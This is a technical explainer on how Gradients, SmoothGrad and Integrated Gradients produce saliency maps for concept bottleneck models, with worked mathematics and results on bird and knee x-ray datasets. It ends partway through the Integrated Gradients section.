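# Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as pixel attribution methods for concept and target predictions

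## Concept bottleneck models and the question of which pixels matter

Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score each pixel of an input image by how much it contributed to one output of a neural network. These scores, called attributions, form a saliency map, which is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. All three methods are post hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without changing or retraining it. People usually apply them to a classifier's final prediction, such as the species of a bird, but they work just as well on a model that first predicts named properties of the bird and then uses them to predict the species.

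A concept bottleneck model may correctly give a sparrow photograph a high score for "striped wing" without relying on the pixels of the wing. Species with striped wings may also tend to have streaked breasts or short, conical beaks, and the network could have learned to use those instead. A saliency map for "striped wing" is an attempt to show whether the wing pixels produced the score.

### A model with named concepts in the middle

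A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers. An image classifier is a function that maps this list to a shorter list of scores, one per class. Training adjusts the function's weights until the right class usually gets the highest score. The values computed between the input and the output need not correspond to anything a person could name.

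A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form $f(g(x))$, where the concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into scores for $k$ nameable concepts, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into the target, which is the final label. The label predictor has no other access to the image. Researchers had tried this approach on faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds a CBM from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict the label of one concept. In the paper's bird model, $g$ is a large pretrained image network and $f$ is a single linear layer, so the model must distinguish 200 species using only 112 concept scores.

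This design is attractive because a person can read and overwrite the concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray, she can change that score and $f$ will recompute the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays graded for severity from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

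They trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images, $f$ learns to predict targets from the true concept labels, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ actually produces, mistakes included. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

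$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises a wrong target $y$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong value of concept $j$, and $i$ runs over the training images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary classifier remains; as it goes to infinity the result approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds. The second value looks tiny, but the inner sum has 112 terms, so the concepts together still carry a weight of 1.12 against the species.

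On the birds, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for an ordinary classifier. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of concept labels wrong. But joint training also uses the species loss to update $g$, which can change the concept scores. A score for "striped wing" may then carry information about the species beyond the stripes, a problem called concept leakage. Joint training is still among the most common choices, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026).

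None of the three schemes constrains which pixels the network uses to predict a concept. The concept loss compares a score with a label and has no term for where in the image the score came from, so a network that predicts wing stripes from the beak is not penalized as long as it gets the label right.

### Three attribution questions

Because a CBM has two parts, "which inputs mattered?" can mean three different things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

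*Pixels to concept.* The user applies an attribution method to one output of $g$ and gets a saliency map for that concept, as in the example of the sparrow's wing. The bird model allows 112 such maps per photograph. The output is often a logit, the raw score before a sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

*Concepts to target.* Applied to $f$, whose inputs are concept scores, the method produces a list of 112 numbers instead of a picture. When $f$ is linear, a natural way to compute each number is to multiply the concept's score by the weight that connects it to the target. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) call this product local importance in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and they warn against ranking concepts by score alone. "Black eye" may score very high on a photograph but contribute almost nothing to the species prediction if its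 weight is close to zero.

A user can also treat $f(g(x))$ as a single function from pixels to target and ask which pixels mattered to the species prediction. This gives one map that combines the effects of all the concepts. If the map is bright over the wing, the wing's pixels influenced the species score, but the map does not show whether they did so through "striped wing", "grey leg" or another concept.

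### Two datasets and two kinds of label

Much of the evidence on concept maps comes from two image collections that Koh and colleagues used. The better known is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, paid crowd workers answered 28 questions about the bird, such as the colour of its belly, and the possible answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes. Workers also clicked on 15 body parts and marked whether each was visible. Wah and colleagues took the median of five workers' clicks as the location of each part. These points allow a rough check of whether a map falls in the right place, though they don't show a part's outline.

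Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes down to 112 concepts. The concepts are one-hot, so a question with several answers becomes several separate concepts. For example, the model scores "solid", "spotted", "striped" and "multi-coloured" wing patterns separately and has no output for "wing pattern" itself.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which they merged into four levels. The ten concepts are ordinal, with graded values instead of yes or no. Four describe bone spurs and four describe sclerosis (hardening of the bone), both at the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone. The other two describe narrowing of the joint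 space on the inner and outer sides.

The two datasets also differ in how images get their concept labels, which matters a great deal for maps. The x-rays have *instance-level labels*: radiologists graded individual knees, so two knees of the same severity can have different concepts, such as a bone spur in one and a narrowed joint in the other. (However, radiologists did not assess spurs and sclerosis in participants who never reached a certain grade, and the dataset records those concepts as absent.) Koh and colleagues' version of CUB has *class-level labels*, which are identical for every image of a species. If crowd workers reported black wings for more than half of the crows, every crow gets the label "black wing". Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, explain the distinction with playing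 cards. The concepts "two" and "hearts" hold for every member of the class "two of hearts", but the cards in "three of a kind" differ from hand to hand, so recording them requires a label for each hand.

Koh and colleagues sensibly used voting because crowd workers are not ornithologists and may disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. They acknowledged that the vote goes wrong where a part is hidden or where males, females and young birds look different. If a branch hides a crow's legs, for example, the label for black legs still applies, and the network can match it only by using pixels that are not legs. More generally, the species determines all 112 labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model could therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its labels.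 They also found that the class-level labels agree with the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

### Concepts with a place and concepts without one

Asking whether an attribution map falls on the right part of an image makes sense only if the concept has such a part. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that suffices to predict the concept completely. A concept predictor respects locality if it uses nothing outside that region. The study excludes global concepts because their region is the whole image, so every predictor respects locality automatically.

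On CUB with class-level labels, a bird's head may be enough to predict the label for its tail, so the definition "suffices to predict" does not by itself single out the tail. People mean the part that the concept names, and the tests rely on human annotation to locate it.

Aysel and colleagues sorted all 112 concepts by body part. They assigned 89 to a single part, including 14 to the tail and 12 to the wing. The remaining 23 are three sizes, two overall shapes, and the colours of the upper parts, the underparts and the whole bird. A map for "small size" that covers the entire bird does not indicate a problem, and it is hard to say what a better map would look like, since a photograph seldom includes a scale. Even these concepts are not strictly global, because they describe the bird rather than the whole image, so a map for primary colour that highlights the sky would still be suspect. All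 ten x-ray concepts are local, and their names include the location.

### Why location matters to a user

Koh and colleagues treat accuracy on held-out images as an estimate of how well predicted concepts align with true ones. This comes fairly close to the view that it doesn't matter which pixels a model uses if its concept scores are right. They add in a footnote, however, that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the held-out images contain the same correlations.

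*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an experiment that shows how this can happen. Birds cut from the CUB photographs were pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species had one kind of background in training, and the pairings were shuffled for the test. An ordinary classifier got the species wrong in 62.7% of test images, and the joint CBM in 48.2%. The bottleneck helped, but the background still affected the model's predictions. The concept error was about 7%, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs, though the comparison is loose because the images were composites.

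People who inspect a model's concepts may be wrong about what evidence the model used. Furby and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees "fracture" among the concepts and assumes that the model relied on the same features she did. If it used other features, its agreement with her is less useful as a second opinion than it appears, and she may overlook something as a result.

Saralajew and colleagues describe a further difficulty with correcting concepts. Suppose the score for "curved beak" really tracks the look of the whole species. A label predictor $f$ trained on such scores learns to use them as evidence about the species. If a person sees that the beak is straight and lowers the score, $f$ treats this correction as evidence about the whole species rather than just the beak. Saralajew and colleagues did not measure interventions, and their argument applies most strongly to sequential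 and joint models, where $f$ learns from the model's own scores. The results of Koh and colleagues are reasonably consistent with it. Corrections worked best on independent models, and in a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Even a successful correction fixes only one prediction. As Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, changing a concept's value does not change the evidence that the concept predictor uses, so the next image may well go wrong in the same way.

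Many concept bottleneck models (CBMs) developed since 2020 build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and take their concepts from a language model instead of human annotators. Knab and colleagues still list the grounding of concepts in the input as a key challenge, with no standard way to measure it. In November 2026, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues proposed a common set of measures in *CBM-Bench*, arguing that researchers still judge CBMs mostly by concept and task accuracy. They found that supervised models can do well on both while their concepts remain weakly tied to the right part of the image.

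*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used the same two datasets and values of $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues. It applied Integrated Gradients to $f$ to see which concepts mattered to a target, and Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to $g$ to see where in the image each concept lay.

If the map for "striped wing" highlights the bird's breast, the model may be using the breast, or it may be using the wing and the attribution method may have highlighted the wrong pixels. The second case is a failure of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Judging how likely such a failure is requires knowing how each method calculates its scores.

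## Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest of the three methods gives each pixel the derivative of one output with respect to that pixel's value. Write $S(x)$ for the output that the user wants to explain, such as the logit for "striped wing" or the score for one species. The gradient map is

$$M(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x},$$

with one entry for every number in the image. If the entry for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel's value by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. Software computes these derivatives by backpropagation, the same procedure that finds the weight updates during training, and one backward pass through the network gives all 268,203 of them.

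*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) proposed such derivatives as explanations for single predictions. One of the paper's models predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, a chemical group that usually makes a compound mutagenic, had positive derivatives in almost all compounds except steroids, where the derivatives were slightly negative. Chemists already knew that steroids are an exception to the usual effect of epoxides.

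Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image networks. They started from a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + M(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0).$$

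The gradient map contains the weights of this local approximation. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they first extended the highlighted area to other pixels of similar colour. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained without location labels.

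A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. In $S = 5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first pixel has a much larger derivative, but the whole output of 0.1 comes from the second. A plain gradient map for "striped wing" therefore shows which pixels need the smallest change to move the score. To get contributions, Integrated Gradients multiplies derivatives by each pixel's distance from a baseline.

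### Logits, probabilities and softmax scores

For a single concept, the user can differentiate either the logit $z$ or its sigmoid, the probability $p$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is a single number for the whole image. At $p = 0.998$ it is about 0.002, so every entry of the probability map is about 500 times smaller than in the logit map. Heatmap software normally rescales each map so that its brightest pixel has a fixed value, which makes the two heatmaps identical. At extreme confidence the factor can round to zero and leave the probability map blank, so the logit is the safer choice.

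This equivalence breaks when gradient maps are averaged, because each image in the average has its own $p$. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients averages over images between a baseline and the photograph. Suppose that 49 of 50 noisy copies have $p = 0.998$ and the last has $p = 0.5$. The logit average weights all copies equally, but the probability average gives the last copy a weight of 0.25 and each of the others 0.002. The last copy then has about 72% of the total weight, so the probability map mostly describes the one copy with an uncertain prediction. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the choice of output made a large difference to gradient-based methods, and that logits gave better localisation for both gradient-based and integration-based methods.

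Species scores usually pass through a softmax, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which makes the probabilities of all species sum to 1. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Big).$$

This formula includes the other species, so the two maps can differ even for a single image. Simonyan and colleagues used logits. In a related experiment, which generated an image to maximise a class's score, they explained that a high probability can come from lowering the other classes' scores, and they wanted to see only the class in question.

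*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows a weakness of logit maps: two softmax classifiers can make identical predictions on all images and have entirely different logit maps. Adding the same function $r(x)$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^{r(x)}$. These factors cancel, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\partial r/\partial x$, and $r$ can be any differentiable function. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image network. After the logits were altered, their heatmaps consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while heatmaps from the probabilities did not change.

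Ordinary training does not add an $r$ chosen to mislead, and logit maps of ordinary networks do tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because $e^{z_c(x)}$ can be read as an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical the image $x$ is of class $c$. Under this reading, the logit gradient points towards more typical images of the class, which is different from showing what separates the class from other classes. For two similar species of gull, a logit map could highlight features that both share.

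Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea on an 18-layer network and CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version to bring the implied density closer to the real images, one to push it further away, and one with a penalty on large gradients. Then they overwrote the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant and measured the remaining accuracy. It was highest with maps from the first and third versions and lowest with maps from the second. Maps from the first and third versions also identified irrelevant pixels for the ordinary network more reliably than its own gradients did. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours the gradients of the probabilities.

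For a CBM, this advice applies more to the target than to the concepts. A sigmoid maps different logits to different probabilities, so adding a nonzero function to the logit for "striped wing" changes its predicted probability. But adding the same function $r$ to every species logit leaves the species probabilities unchanged. A user who wants to know why the model scored one species above another can differentiate the difference between their logits, in which $r$ cancels.

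### Flat outputs and jittery derivatives

Even with the right output, a gradient can be close to zero at a pixel that matters. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a one-pixel model

$$S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0 and the map is black, even though setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This effect, called saturation, can hide several pixels at once. In $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, either pixel alone is enough for the full score, but both derivatives are zero. Likewise, a network that needs only one clear stripe to predict "striped wing" could give no gradient to any stripe on a wing that has several. Using the logit instead of the probability doesn't help,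 because the flat stretch lies inside the network, not in the final sigmoid.

Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed the problem. At the centre of a cluster of points from one class, the probability of that class peaks, so its gradient is zero. Second derivatives can still reveal which direction matters there. They conceded that derivatives give no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat.

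The opposite problem is a derivative that changes too fast. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to a photograph, then moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The two look the same to a person, and the network (Inception v3) classified the image correctly at every step. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed greatly, even relative to the largest entry in the whole map.

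For example, the function $S(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line $S = x$, which has slope 1, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar sine term to show that two models with nearly equal losses can have very different gradients, so this weakness affects concept outputs as well. A ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them. The resulting heatmap has bright specks scattered over both the bird and the sky.

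### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad reduces the specks by averaging. The user adds random noise to the photograph, drawing a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, and computes the gradient map of the chosen output for the noisy copy. After $n$ such copies, the user averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

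Baehrens and colleagues had proposed something similar in an appendix. To handle outliers in the training data, they suggested taking the mean of all gradients in a small cube around the point.

SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a share of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. They found that 10% to 20% removed most specks while keeping the structure of the picture, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, a SmoothGrad map takes about 50 times as much computation as a gradient map, and maps for all 112 bird concepts take 5,600 backward passes per photograph.

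They chose these settings by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. They checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether the maps for two objects in one picture, such as a cat and a dog, differed in the right way. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad more coherent than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, with the greatest benefit on uniform backgrounds. A coherent map looks right to a person who expects the model to use the object, but that is weak evidence that the model does use it. The evidence is even weaker for a concept map, because we don't know whether the model uses the wing.

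Display choices also affect how a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues cap the brightest values, usually at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise turn the rest of the map black. On photographs they also take absolute values, because the sign of a derivative depends on context. For example, darkening a dark ball on a bright background raises the score for "ball", and so does lightening a white ball on a dark background. Taking absolute values makes pixels that lower the score indistinguishable from pixels that raise it.

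### The gradient of a blurred model

It is possible to say exactly what the average estimates. Define a blurred version of the output,

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x + \varepsilon)\big],$$

whose value at $x$ is the mean of $S$ over a cloud of noisy images around $x$. The blur acts on the model's output as a function of pixel values, and has nothing to do with putting the photograph out of focus. For a continuous function such as a ReLU network's logit, differentiating the mean gives the same result as taking the mean of the derivatives:

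$$\frac{\partial S_\sigma(x)}{\partial x} = \mathbb{E}\big[M(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side by random sampling. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives it this way and proves that the estimate is unbiased and converges as the number of copies grows. Adding copies therefore brings the map closer to the gradient of $S_\sigma$ rather than the gradient of $S$. The same derivation covers NoiseGrad, which multiplies the network's weights by random factors close to 1 instead of adding noise to the image, and FusionGrad, which does both.

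In the jittery example, the blur multiplies the ripple by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, where $m = 10{,}000$ is the ripple's frequency. With noise of $\sigma = 0.001$, this factor is $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero, so the average derivative is 1, the slope of the underlying line.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a second interpretation of SmoothGrad that needs no derivatives. They prove that with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad equals the covariance between each pixel's noisy value and the model's output, divided by $\sigma^2$. These values are also the slopes of the linear model that best fits the outputs for the noisy copies. A pixel is bright in a SmoothGrad map when the score tends to vary with the noise added to that pixel.

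Agarwal and colleagues also explain why the maps are steadier. If no gradient is longer than $G$, the expected SmoothGrad maps of two photographs at distance $d$ differ by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the bound. The number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels, which helps explain why a few dozen copies can suffice for an image with hundreds of thousands of inputs. In their experiments, they needed far fewer copies than the theoretical guarantee requires.

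Blurring does much less for saturation. In the model $S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the derivative of a noisy copy is 1 if the noise carries the pixel below 1 and 0 otherwise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this requires a draw more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the expected gradient is

$$P(\varepsilon < -1) = \Phi(-2) \approx 0.023,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The pixel accounts for the whole output and receives 2.3% of the slope that it would have on the rising part of the curve. With 50 copies there is also a 32% chance that none of them reaches the slope, which leaves the pixel at exactly zero. And this is generous to SmoothGrad. If the pixel's values run from 0 to 2, then $\sigma = 0.5$ is 25% of the range. At the recommended maximum of 20% the expected gradient falls to 0.006.

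This problem can be worse for larger images. Suppose the model responds to the mean of 100 pixels, all with value 2. Independent noise largely cancels in the mean, so the mean's standard deviation is now 0.05 and the slope is 20 standard deviations away.

Smilkov and colleagues justify averaging only as a way to reduce the effect of local fluctuation. They discuss saturation as a problem that Integrated Gradients and similar methods address. Some descriptions of SmoothGrad nonetheless present it as a solution to both problems, including Galinkin's *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), which says its developers intended it to solve both.

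### Squares and variances

Averaging signed derivatives can hide pixels that strongly affect the model's output. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, the two cancel and the pixel looks irrelevant. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad keep such pixels visible. SmoothGrad-Squared usually means the average of the squared derivatives, and VarGrad is their variance across the noisy copies. Under these definitions, SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of the SmoothGrad value plus VarGrad.

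| Derivatives in two noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Square of the average | Average of the squares | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Papers define SmoothGrad-Squared differently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average, which ranks pixels exactly as the absolute value of plain SmoothGrad does. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses a different formula, and in its retraining tests SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed plain SmoothGrad. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

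Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) show in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that VarGrad depends only on how the gradient changes near the photograph, not on the gradient at the photograph. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad is zero for every pixel, including those with the largest weights. If a network computed "striped wing" as a weighted sum of wing pixels, the VarGrad map for that concept would be blank. Bright pixels in a VarGrad map show where the model's response is irregular, not necessarily where it is strong.

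Seo and colleagues also conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They expand the average as a Taylor series, which gives the original gradient plus a sum of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of $\sigma$. In their view, none of these terms represents smoothing. But this series is the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur, so the higher-derivative terms together account for the smoothing. The series also works poorly for ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the saturated example, every derivative at $x = 2$ is zero, so the series predicts a SmoothGrad value of 0. The true value is 0.023, because the noise moves some samples past a kink that does not affect the derivatives at $x = 2$. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a smooth approximation of the network.

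A more useful account comes from Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They break the model's output into waves, where a wave's frequency is the rate at which the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, which is why a ripple of height 0.001 could dominate the derivative above. Noise suppresses fast waves. For the average of squared derivatives, the two effects combine to give a wave of frequency $\omega$ the weight

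$$\|\omega\|^2 \, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}.$$

This weight is small for very slow and very fast waves and peaks at a frequency proportional to $1/\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore makes the map cleaner and also shifts its emphasis to features of the model that vary half as fast.

Two noise levels can therefore rank the same pixels in opposite orders, as Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove for SmoothGrad-Squared. They warn against tuning the noise until the map shows what one expected. A researcher who tries several levels and keeps the one that puts "striped wing" on the wing has learned little about the model. Mehrpanah et al. propose either setting $\sigma$ to the level at which the weighting best matches the model's own mix of frequencies or combining maps from many levels. A simpler precaution is to report the settings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature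 Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on choices of this sort and that a heatmap means little unless those choices are stated.

### Does the noise belong to the model?

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the specks in a gradient map come from a flaw in the method or show that the network really relies on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean its maps, still calls this uncertain.

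Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that much of the noise comes from the model in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a smoothed version of ReLU to ReLU itself. They then measured the graininess of the plain gradient maps on three image datasets, with ten random starts for each setting. On average, networks with sharper activations had grainier maps. Because the attribution method stayed the same, the extra grain must reflect a difference between the networks.

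On this view, SmoothGrad gets its clean maps by explaining a substitute, the blurred model, and the paper calls the resulting discrepancy an explanation gap. Whether this counts as unfaithful depends on what the user wants to know. The exact gradient describes the effect of changes of perhaps a thousandth of a pixel's range, which no one who asks about wing stripes has in mind. The gradient of the blurred model reflects the effect of visible changes, which is closer to what such a user wants to know. But the blurred model is a different function, and at 20% noise it may not make the same prediction. Users can check this by looking at the concept scores of the noisy copies, which the network has to compute anyway. If the probability of "striped wing" drops from 0.998 to around 0.5 with the noise added, the average map describes a model that can hardly detect the stripes.

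A related objection is that Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside their valid range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 photographs, with 20% noise and 50 noisy copies of each. On average, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. Very dark and very bright pixels are affected most, because noise pushes a pixel already at the limit out of range half the time.

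Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level by its value's distance from the nearer limit. At the recommended setting, $\sigma$ is that distance divided by about 2.24, so a mid-grey pixel receives noise of 22% of the range and a pure black one receives none. On VGG16, another standard network, AdaptGrad's maps scored 0.561 on a measure of how concentrated they are, compared with 0.542 for plain gradients and 0.533 for SmoothGrad.

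These numbers do not establish that invalid pixel values caused the leftover specks. If a photograph's values were spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad would use an average noise level of about 11%, roughly half that of the SmoothGrad maps in the comparison, and the lower level could explain some of the difference. A concentrated map is also not necessarily faithful. In concept maps, AdaptGrad adds almost no noise to a black wing and a great deal to a grey background, so the amount of smoothing depends on the bird's colour. Even with AdaptGrad, a photograph covered in noise is still unlike anything in the training set.

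Two 2026 papers build on the same average. *DAVE* adapts it to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, by averaging a component of the gradient instead of the raw gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses the blurred model because its stability theorem requires a gradient that changes continuously, which a ReLU network lacks until it is blurred.

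Another approach is to train a network so that its plain gradients are steady. Smilkov and colleagues found in 2017 that adding noise to the training images made maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad made them cleaner still. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses adversarial training, in which the network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. The maps became sparser and changed less under small changes to the input, but they could now shift even when the prediction stayed the same and the logits barely moved. Placing a Gaussian filter in one of the network's middle layers reduced this problem, and 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. However, such training produces a different model, so its maps don't show which pixels a hospital's or bird survey's existing CBM uses.

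## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gets around saturation by using gradients from many images instead of one. It starts from a reference image called the baseline, often plain black, changes it into the photograph in small steps, and adds up how much each pixel's change affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They compared the baseline to the absence of a cause, which people imagine when they decide what to blame for an outcome.

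### From the baseline to the photograph

Write $x'$ for the baseline, $x$ for the photograph and $S$ for the output to explain. The image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the photograph at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the images in between are darkened copies of the photograph. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

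The integral is the average derivative for that input along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the input travels. Their product is the input's contribution to the change in the output. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each of which takes one backward pass:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

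With $m = 1$, the sum contains only the gradient at the photograph. If the baseline is also zero everywhere, the result is each pixel's value multiplied by its derivative, which is an older method called Input×Gradient. This method gives exact contributions for a linear model, but it fails on a saturated output, as a plain gradient map does. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with Input×Gradient in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They added pixels to an image in order of attribution, then removed them in the same order, and scored each method by the difference in the model's confidence between the two procedures. Integrated Gradients scored better in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks.

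The sign of an attribution is easier to interpret than the sign of a derivative. A positive attribution means that moving the pixel from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output. Sundararajan and colleagues sum the attributions across the three colour channels into one signed number per pixel. For a retinal photograph, their map for a diabetic eye disease was positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them. They concluded that the network relied on the boundaries.

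### Completeness and the number of steps

The attributions add up to the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline. To prove this property, called completeness, apply the chain rule to the output along the path:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $S(x) - S(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

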